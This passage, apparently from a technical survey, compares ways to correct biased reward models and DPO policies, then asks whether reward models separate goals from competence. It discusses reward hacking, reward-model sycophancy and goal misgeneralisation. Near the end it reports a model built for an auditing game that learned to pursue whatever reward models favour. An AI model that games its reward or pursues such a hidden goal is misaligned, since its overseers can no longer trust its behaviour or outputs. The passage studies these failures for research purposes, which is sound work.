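Once an audit has shown that a reward favours something it shouldn't, such as length or flattery, the developer can correct the reward model and retrain the policy on the corrected scores. Alternatively, the developer can change the preference data or the loss and retrain the policy directly. A developer who used DPO has only the second option, because there is no separate reward model to correct.

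| | Patch the reward model | Change the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correction | Edit the model, add a correction to its scores, or refit it to better labels | Add, drop, reweight or relabel pairs |
| Check it early | Score test pairs that isolate the flaw | No early check |
| Retrain the policy | Generate new answers, score them and update the policy | Run DPO again from the reference policy |
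| Check the result | Test the policy's answers | Test the policy's answers |

The main advantage of correcting an explicit reward model is that a developer can reject a bad patch before training a policy. Scoring a few thousand test pairs takes far less computing than a training run. With DPO, every attempted fix requires a full training run. But the early check can mislead, because Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on fixed test texts cannot show whether a bias has gone or only moved. Both methods therefore end with tests of the policy.

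### A patch worked by hand

In the three-answer example, answers A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ was 1. Suppose 1.5 of C's 2 points turn out to be an unearned bonus for flattery. The corrected rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5.

| Answer | Reference policy | Old policy | Change in reward | Old policy × $e^{\text{change}}$ | Patched policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
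| B | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.53 | −1.5 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

A developer with a reward model can start again from the reference policy. Multiplying its probabilities by $e^{0}$, $e^{1}$ and $e^{0.5}$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 0.33, and dividing by their sum gives the last column. The fifth column leads to the same place from the old policy. Its entries add up to 0.59, and dividing by that also gives 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The two calculations agree because exponentials multiply. If $\Delta$ is the change in reward,

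$$\pi_{\text{new}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r+\Delta)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The second calculation uses neither the old reward nor the reference policy, so a developer who has a small table of answers and knows the size of the correction can patch a reward-free policy exactly.

The preference labels cannot show how large the correction should be. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that if all labellers share a bias, their judgements look the same whether or not the favoured feature is truly valuable. People who think C is worth 2 points produce the same labels as people who think it is worth 0.5 and give flattery a bonus of 1.5. Somebody has to decide which is the case, or collect judgements from people who don't share the bias. This limit applies to both routes.

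A language model adds a second difficulty. Rescaling its probabilities takes a sum over every possible answer, which is as impossible to compute as $Z(x)$ in the DPO derivation. There are two ways round it:

- **Sampling.** If the correction is always a penalty, the developer can draw an answer from the old policy and keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, drawing again after each rejection. In the example, this keeps every A and B but only 22% of the Cs, and takes 1.7 draws per answer on average.
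- **Training.** The developer can run reinforcement learning with the old policy as the reference policy and $\Delta$ as the only reward. The best policy for that objective is the patched one.

Sampling works only if the old policy still gives good answers reasonably often. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the old policy would give C almost every time and B about once in 15,000 answers, although B is the best answer after the patch. The developer would then have to retrain. Both sampling and retraining require something that can detect the flaw in any answer, which amounts to a small reward model for the correction alone.

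The same idea works for robots, where a correction at one step also changes the value of earlier steps. Residual Q-learning (2023) learns only the change in the Q-function. According to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), its update needs the old policy and the change in reward but not the old reward or Q-function. In that paper, the change in reward is −1 at each step where a person triggers an emergency stop. *MEReQ* (2024) instead infers the missing part of the reward from the moments when a person takes over. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses the same problem and notes that the old policy may come purely from imitating demonstrations. These methods all assume that the old policy was the best one for some unknown reward plus a bonus for randomness, which real training only approximates.

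### Learning a correction from new comparisons

In most cases nobody can write down the correction, and the developer has to learn it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person wrote by hand and keep it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), fits a network $g$ that adds a correction to each step:

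$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s')=\hat r(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

The reasoning is that a hand-written reward may be wrong about only a few kinds of step, so the correction can be simpler than the whole reward. Each round has three parts:

1. Train a policy with PPO on the current reward.
2. Record $k$ episodes from this policy and $k$ from a reference policy, and compare every episode in one group with every episode in the other.
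3. Fit $g$ again to all the comparisons so far.

The choice of which episodes to compare matters because a policy that exploits a flawed reward explores badly. In one test, an agent in a small grid world should water tomatoes, but it also earns reward by stepping on a sprinkler square that makes dry tomatoes look watered. A rival method compared the flawed policy's episodes only with one another. Because the agent kept heading for the sprinkler, the comparisons covered only the tomatoes along the way and gave the method no information about the rest. Comparisons with the reference policy show what the flawed policy fails to do.

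The loss has three terms. Let $\tau_w$ and $\tau_l$ be the preferred and rejected episodes, and $g(\tau)$ the total correction over an episode. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly, and $D^-$ the rest. PBRR minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r+g)+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2+g(\tau_l)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_w)^2.$$

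The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second discourages changes where the original reward was right. Where it was wrong, the third penalises raising the reward of the preferred behaviour. Suppose the original reward gives 50 points for standing at the sprinkler and 20 for watering some tomatoes, and a person prefers the watering. Either raising the 20 or lowering the 50 would fit the label, but with the third term, training mostly lowers the 50. Without the two extra terms, the repaired reward gave too much credit to the reference policy's mediocre actions, and results were worse and less stable in every environment. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as comparisons accumulate, so the method can still learn to raise rewards that were too low.

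The other three environments simulated situations with higher stakes. A reward for managing a pandemic left out the political damage from lockdowns, and its policy kept strict lockdowns when infections were low. A reward for giving insulin to a diabetic patient counted money, and its policy sacrificed the patient's health. A reward for the average speed of traffic led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance.

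| Environment | Comparisons per round | After two rounds, against learning a reward from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid world | 361 | Much better |
| Traffic | 361 | About equal |
| Insulin | 1,521 | Much better |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | Much better |

Learning from scratch was also erratic. After 1,800 comparisons in the grid world, the learned reward function rewarded standing on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one tomato instead of watering them all. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every other method, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

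Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured each policy's true reward rather than benchmark accuracy. They also trained new policies from scratch on the finished repaired reward, and this worked reliably. Longer training on it did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually fell in the insulin task, so some exploitable errors remained. The labels are the weaker point, because a script generated them from the true reward. The pandemic task used over 12,000 comparisons in two rounds, more than twice what Christiano and colleagues collected from people for a whole Atari game. A person would have to watch only 158 episodes per round but make 6,241 judgements.

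### Editing the last layer

Some flaws need no new training at all. An explicit reward model's score is $u\cdot h$, and Fein and colleagues removed the part of the representation $h$ that carries a bias. To find it, they took answers with the biased feature and matching answers without it, averaged the representations of each group, and subtracted:

$$p=\frac{\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}\rVert}.$$

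For length, the two groups were correct answers to school maths questions, averaging 171 words, and wordier versions of the same answers, averaging 477. The researchers then projected the direction out of every representation:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the projection removes everything along $p$. Suppose representations have two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and $u$ is (2, 0.5). A short correct answer at (1, 1) scores 2.5, and a long wrong one at (0, 6) scores 3. Projecting out length changes the scores to 2 and 0. Because the last layer is linear, the result is the same as replacing $u$ with $u-\alpha(u\cdot p)\,p$, so the repair only changes the weights in $u$.

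They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on DeBERTa. Three biases yielded to the edit:

- **Length.** The older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones had the opposite fault and scored short wrong answers above long correct ones, probably because their developers had corrected too far. The edit shrank the gap in both directions.
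- **Uncertainty.** Hedging a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The edit reduced this penalty in all five models.
- **Position.** Scores depended on where the correct option stood in a list. The edit clearly reduced this in three models.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits and 69.3% with all three applied. The strength $\alpha$ still has to be chosen carefully. In a related test of whether a reward model favours confident wording only when the answer is right, the full edit raised one model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13.

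Two biases were hard to correct. The first was sycophancy. On questions that the reward models got right when the user made no suggestion, they scored agreement above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested a wrong one. The edit could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. Agreement is often a good sign, so the network represents it in the same direction as useful information. The second bias was a preference for the writing style of particular language models, which explained 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks for the most affected styles.

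Fein and colleagues tested edited rewards with best-of-64 sampling but did not train a policy on them. In the sampling test, the length edit raised accuracy on maths questions from 62.1% to 62.8%. It also improved the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (September 2026) did train policies in *BIASREDUCER*. They also edit only the last layer, but they prepare edits in advance for length, confidence, sycophancy and other attributes, then choose among them for each new set of answers. The choice needs no labels because it depends only on how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores. They set each edit's strength to the value that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a set amount.

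The edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, which contains pairs where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. Accuracy also rose by 18.0 points on a set of human votes in which style and preference conflict, and by 6.9 on a benchmark of judging biases. Retraining the reward models with an established method raised accuracy by only 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, respectively.

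The researchers then ran GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting policies.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
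| Llama, 3 billion parameters | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the edited reward produced less wordy and less sycophantic policies. Quality improved for one policy and stayed the same for the other, so the clear gain was in reducing side effects of training. The drop in sycophancy doesn't necessarily contradict Fein and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. The judge's score doesn't show whether the policies also became less likely to agree with users who were right.

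*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) presents a method that trains the reward model to carry less information about answer length. Judges preferred the resulting PPO policies even though the policies' answers were shorter.

### Reweighting the pairs

Many flaws in a reward model come from its preference data, and a developer can correct them by reweighting the training pairs, without collecting more. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model that relied on style. They sampled many versions of the model with slightly altered parameters. If the versions that fit a training pair better also did better on RM-Bench Hard, that was a reason to give the pair more weight. They then solved for a weight for each of the 74,508 training pairs, choosing weights that should raise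 accuracy on the Hard pairs and lower it on the Easy pairs, where style favours the right answer. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the weighted data.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy (style favours the right answer) | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal (styles match) | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard (style favours the wrong answer) | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
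| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The new model gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy, in line with the target. It relied less on style but did not judge better overall. Both the target and the main test came from RM-Bench, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

Weights on individual pairs can help trace a side effect to specific training data. On safety questions that a model should answer, accuracy on the Easy pairs fell by 44 points. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 because the full answers were much longer. Restoring the weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points and kept the gain on the Hard pairs.

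The method needs a lot of compute. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each new target requires another training run. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points on a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points on a Llama model.

The output is a list of weights, so a reward-free method could also use it. DPO would multiply each pair's loss by its weight and reverse the 5% of pairs with negative weights, as the reward model's training did. Wang and colleagues did not try this, nor did they train a policy on their corrected reward model. The poor transfer to Llama is a reason for caution, since the pairs that mislead a reward model may not be the ones that mislead a DPO policy. The developer would still need to train a reward model to get the weights.

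### Correcting the DPO loss

The first corrections inside DPO addressed answer length. R-DPO, from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), adds a length term to the loss. SamPO, from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), compares the same number of tokens from both answers, so that the longer one doesn't gain from its extra tokens.

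Ferrara and colleagues generalise the idea to any feature that a program can detect in an answer. Their loss, Bias-Adjusted DPO, adds one number $\theta$ for how much labellers favour the feature:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta\,(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big).$$

Here $u$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers, and $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if not. Training fits $\theta$ together with the policy, and the developer discards $\theta$ afterwards. Suppose $\theta$ is 1 and the policy rates two answers equally. The label has strength 0.5 in ordinary DPO. Here it has strength 0.27 if only the winner has the feature, because bias partly explains the win, and 0.73 if only the loser has it. If both answers have the feature or neither does, the strength is the same as in ordinary DPO.

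The researchers first introduced a bias by signing every answer with a first name associated with a gender and an ethnicity, then having 60 simulated labellers vote with a known preference for some names. The reference policies used each kind of name about half the time. After DPO, the favoured kinds appeared 96% to 99% of the time. Bias-Adjusted DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift, with no loss of judged quality.

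The second test used real labellers, who tend to favour longer answers. The last column of the table shows how much better the implicit reward predicts labels when the two answers differ in length than when they don't. A value near zero means the reward no longer relies on length, and a negative value suggests it has begun to favour short answers.

| Method | Tokens per answer, 0.5 billion parameters | Tokens per answer, 8 billion parameters | Reliance on length, 8 billion parameters |
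|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 378 | 9.5 points |
| Bias-Adjusted DPO | 341 | 344 | 3.4 points |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 | −3.8 points |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 6.1 points |

Bias-Adjusted DPO removed about half of the lengthening. R-DPO went further and reversed the bias. At the strength its inventors recommend, R-DPO also made the smaller policy rely on formatting instead of length, the substitution Lamparth and colleagues warned about. That policy's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and the share using Markdown rose to 70%, from 58% under the reference policy.

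The new loss removes only the biases that the developer specifies. When researchers planted two biases in the data and specified only one, the other stayed in the policy. By default, training also keeps whatever bias the reference policy had. The developer can set a different target, such as equal use of both kinds of name, but cannot determine the right target from the labels.

### Adding new pairs

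Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove a flaw. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains that DPO can reduce its loss by using any feature that predicts the winner, whether or not the feature caused the preference. The data have to change so that the feature no longer predicts the winner. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) adds that this must hold within each subject. Markers common in maths answers might predict the winner in one subject and the loser in another, and a check on the whole dataset would miss this.

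Tie training adds pairs that differ only in style, with winners picked at random. Suppose the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 73% of the time, which implies a reward of 1 for length. Mixing in an equal number of random ties lowers the win rate to 62% and the implied reward to 0.47. With nine ties for every original pair, the reward falls to 0.09. Ties therefore shrink the flaw but don't eliminate it, and *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) derives this limit for a simplified policy.

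An explicit reward model can also help choose the new pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve for how much of a reward model's score comes from length alone and corrects for it. When the corrected model labelled pairs for DPO, the preferred and rejected responses were closer in length, and the policies improved on several benchmarks. The debiasing term in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* also works inside the DPO loss, with the clearest gains for a model with no earlier preference training.

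*DeDPO* (2026) uses "debiased" in a different sense. It trains image generators on many cheap labels from AI systems and uses a method from causal inference to correct for their errors. The results matched or exceeded those from training on human labels alone.

### Correcting answers at run time

A developer who cannot retrain a policy can correct the policy's output instead. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) plans each of a robot's movements using the old policy and an added reward, without knowing the original reward. It balanced the old and new goals better than a planner that optimised only the added reward, though policies retrained over four million steps of practice did better still.

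The word-by-word judge that Raheem tested can also explain what is wrong with a biased word so that the language model can try again. This raised fairness by up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 when models filled in single words in 200 English and Urdu prompts that invite stereotypes. The judge acts as a reward model, so a developer who avoided training one would still be relying on one. Without a judge, the model can check its own words against written principles, but weaker models did this poorly.

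Checking every word is slow, so Raheem added a quick yes-or-no test for whether a word could carry bias. With GPT-4o-mini, 13% of words needed the full correction, and generating the text took about twice as much computing as usual. With a small Gemma model, the test flagged 95% of words and saved almost no computing.

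## Whether a reward model separates goals from competence

Developers can test, repair and replace an explicit reward model without changing the policy. Some people conclude from this that the two-stage method also separates a system's goal from its competence. If so, a developer could give a capable system a better goal without weakening it, or make it more capable without changing its goal. DPO and IPL would lose this advantage, because neither stores the reward in a separate network.

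Whether the conclusion holds depends on what "separate" means. It can mean at least four things:

- **Separate weights.** One network holds the goal and another holds the skill.
- **Separate training stages.** The developer finishes learning the goal before training a policy to achieve it.
- **Separate roles at run time.** While the system operates, one part proposes actions and another part judges them.
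- **Separate content.** The reward model holds only what people want, and the policy holds only knowledge and skill.

The two-stage method stores the reward model and the policy in separate weights, which is why Fein and colleagues could edit five reward models without training a policy. But the two often start from the same language model, so their initial weights may be nearly identical.

Training the reward model and the policy in separate stages is a scheduling choice. Christiano and colleagues trained the two side by side, and many later methods alternate between them. A pause between stages gives the developer time to inspect the reward, but it doesn't change what either network contains. Whether a reward model separates goals from competence therefore depends on what each network contains and what it does at run time.

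### Reusing a reward in a changed environment

The best argument that a reward model separates goals from competence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 and called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Transferability matters most here, because a goal that is separate from skill should still be correct when the situation calls for different skills.

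Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left route reaches a goal in three moves and the right route in five. The final move earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the Q-values at the fork are 0.81 for left and 0.66 for right. Then somebody blocks the left route just past the fork. The reward is still correct, because the goal hasn't moved, and a robot retrained on it will learn to go right. The old Q-function still gives 0.81 for left, so a robot that follows it will keep pushing against the barrier.

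The formula that Hejna and Sadigh use in IPL can recover the reward from the Q-function, but only with next states from the old environment. There, going left led to a state worth 0.9, so the implied reward is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. In the new environment, a robot that goes left hits the barrier and stays at the fork, which has a value of 0.81 under the old network. The formula then gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.08, a small reward for each collision. Colliding forever would earn a discounted total of 0.81, more than the 0.66 for walking round. To move IPL's reward to a new environment, a developer has to compute it from recordings or a simulator of the old one and store the results, which amounts to building an explicit reward model.

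An explicit reward doesn't always transfer either. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to potential shaping, which adds a bonus $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward without changing the optimal behaviour. Demonstrations from one environment aren't enough to determine whether a learned reward contains such a bonus. If the bonus is tied to actions, the reward becomes wrong when the same action leads to a different state. In the extreme case, the learned reward is the expert's advantage, $Q-V$, which only rewards copying the expert.

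Their method, AIRL, splits the learned score into two networks:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The network $g$ takes only the current state as input and serves as the reward, while $h$ accounts for the shaping. $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states meet a condition on how they connect. Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must depend on the state alone to remain correct under every change in the environment's dynamics.

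They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. They disabled and shrank its two front legs, then trained a new policy on each learned reward. The figures are averages over five runs.

| What the developer carried over | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| The old policy | −58.8 |
| A reward learned from whole trajectories, seeing only states | −43.4 |
| AIRL's reward, seeing only states | 130.3 |
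| The true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. The old policy didn't move forward at all. In a second test, the researchers moved a wall in a small maze, and only the reward that depended solely on the state consistently led the agent to the goal.

These results support Ng and Russell, with two reservations. The transferred reward earned less than half of what the true reward did. The restricted reward also did worse when the environment stayed the same: on the Half-Cheetah running task, a policy scored 892 with it and 1,840 with an unrestricted reward. Separate weights weren't enough to make the reward transfer, because the developer also had to limit the reward network's inputs. *oIRL* (2020) likewise describes learned rewards as generally entangled with the dynamics of their environment.

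Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether a learned reward is good enough. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ the thing a developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if, for the true reward $R^*$ and any other reward $R'$,

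$$f(R')=f(R^*)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R')=g(R^*).$$

To pass the test, every reward that fits the data as well as the true one must also give the right result. This is harder when the developer wants the best policy in several environments instead of one. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is everything a developer could compute from it.

Suppose a robot arm grips a can successfully half the time, and the episode ends there. One reward function gives 2 for a success and 0 for a failure, and another gives 1 either way. Gripping has a Q-value of 1 under both, so the Q-value alone can't be used to determine which reward function produced it. If a better gripper raises the success rate to 90%, the Q-value rises to 1.8 under the first reward function and stays at 1 under the second.

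A developer can use DPO's implicit reward for a chatbot's complete answers to train another policy, because no later steps affect the score of a complete answer. Scores for single tokens don't carry over as well, because the token-level Q-function that Shi and colleagues describe depends on how the reference policy would finish the answer.

### Knowledge and leanings inside the reward model

A reward model needs factual knowledge to judge answers, so it can't represent only what people want. Suppose a policy answers "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time when a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a reward model with a factual error scores "Sydney" 1 point higher. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the best policy for that reward answers "Canberra" only 14% of the time. The labelers wanted correct answers, but the reward model's factual error has become part of the objective.

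The effect is harder to spot when a reward model's knowledge and preferences mix. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a blunt wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. After the researchers removed the direction that encoded hedging, the scores followed a more sensible pattern. Each model favored direct answers on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers where it ranked them incorrectly. The edited score for confidence therefore depended partly on the model's knowledge.

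A reward model also inherits biases that don't come from the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the earlier tests of one-word answers, in which two reward models from the same developer had ranked "LOVE" and "freedom" first. They asked ten public reward models 54 variations of questions such as what the greatest or the worst thing ever is, then ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends".

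The split was by base model, the language model each reward model started from. On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On negative questions the pattern reversed. Among the ten top-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The language models gave these words probabilities that differed in the same way, even before any instruction training.

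To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with identical settings and labels. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a different dataset, offsetting it took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

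The tests focus on one-word answers and one pair of values, so they don't measure how much these leanings affect ordinary conversations. They are still good evidence that a reward model's content isn't separate from its base model, because the researchers kept the labels fixed and changed only the base model. A developer who chooses a base model for its competence also gets its leanings, and a modest set of labels doesn't remove them.

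Reward-free methods also have this problem. Christian and colleagues computed an implicit reward for each token from two existing language models by weighting the log-ratio of the token's probabilities by their average. In the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

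In DPO, every implicit reward starts at zero, so the leanings enter mainly through the reference policy, which the trained policy must stay close to. In the two-stage method, they can enter through both the reference policy and the reward model. The experiments included no DPO policy, so it isn't clear whether DPO leaves a smaller bias in the finished policy.

### Splitting human choices into goals and ability

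The labels already mix goals with competence, because a person's choices depend on what they want and how well they judge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can separate the two. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including good judgement and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

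Suppose a person always orders tea instead of coffee. They may like tea and choose well, like coffee and reliably choose the wrong drink, or have no preference and order tea from habit. All three explanations predict every order. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when faced with such ambiguity, also fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. If you take a reasonable account of a person, reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. Some absurd accounts, such as one that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever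 the person does, are even simpler than the reasonable one. Their measure depends on the programming language, so the argument requires a "reasonable" language, a term without an agreed definition.

Learning from comparisons avoids this only by making an assumption. The Bradley-Terry model takes for granted that people tend to choose the answer with the higher reward. The same labels fit a person whose rewards all have the opposite sign and who tends to choose the lower one:

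$$\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\sigma\big((-r(B))-(-r(A))\big).$$

Nobody believes the reversed account, but it fits the data, and only the assumption rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative because it concerns how people ought to be understood, which no observation can establish.

The assumption does little harm when labellers judge well, but more when they take shortcuts. If Ziegler and colleagues' labellers used copied sentences as a quick check on summaries, the reward model could not distinguish this shortcut from a preference for copying. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of how rewards lead to behaviour are wrong in most applications. DPO and IPL use the same Bradley-Terry model, so this objection applies equally to methods with and without an explicit reward model.

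### What the trained policy pursues

Even a perfect reward model wouldn't guarantee that goals and competence are separate at run time. In the usual two-stage method, the developer can delete the reward model after training and the policy will behave exactly as before. Whatever goal the system then has is in the policy's weights, mixed with its skills.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether that goal matches the reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

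The reward in this experiment was correct, so auditing it would have found no fault. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same points in every training level, and the agent learned the apparently easier one. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but does not pursue the intended goal. They consider it potentially worse than a loss of skill, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than one that gets stuck.

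Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran an experiment in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, but an untrained script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent being better at dodging hazards. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

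Other games gave similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewarded opening chests, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys it didn't need when they were plentiful.

Langosco and colleagues showed the critic, PPO's value model, 950 images from CoinRun levels. It valued the end of the level highly whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimates peaked when the agent was beside the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. The true reward was for reaching the coin, the critic valued the wall most highly, and the policy moved right. The critic had trained the policy, but the policy had not learned the critic's goal.

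Researchers had argued earlier that this could happen. Langosco and colleagues say that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, was perhaps the first to distinguish failures of goals from failures of capability. The paper is mainly about trained networks that run a search of their own, for an objective that may differ from the one the designer specified. CoinRun doesn't test that idea, because an agent can move right without running a search.

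In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and that the trained network need not represent the reward or seek it. On this view, a reward model is better understood as a training tool than as a description of the trained system's goal.

More varied training can help an agent learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. This remedy works if the developer knows which features of the training data happen to coincide, which was obvious in CoinRun but seldom is in a large collection of conversations.

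An explicit reward model helps with this remedy, because it can score a policy's behaviour in new situations without new labels. If the reward itself confuses two goals, though, the extra training will repeat the confusion. Armstrong and colleagues addressed this second problem with a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI:

1. The algorithm compared the original training data with unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels.
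2. It produced two candidate rewards that both fitted the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.
3. A person looked at an image that scored highly under each and chose the right one.
4. The agent trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps in the new levels.

The agent then collected the coin 71.7% of the time. Without the person's choice, an agent trained on the average of the two candidates collected it 65.4% of the time. The reward model was useful because its two possible goals were explicit enough for a person to choose between them. But the agent had to train again before the choice affected its behavior, and the test covered only one game.

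There is also evidence that a language model can represent what a reward model favours. Before the 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained their model to act on some of its false beliefs about reward models, and it also acted on others that training had never rewarded. It had apparently learned something like "do what reward models like", and used its general knowledge to decide what that meant. Turner's argument allows for this outcome but doesn't treat it as the default. The researchers built the model to behave this way, so the result shows that a policy can acquire such a goal, but not how often ordinary preference training produces one.

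### Systems that consult the scorer as they run

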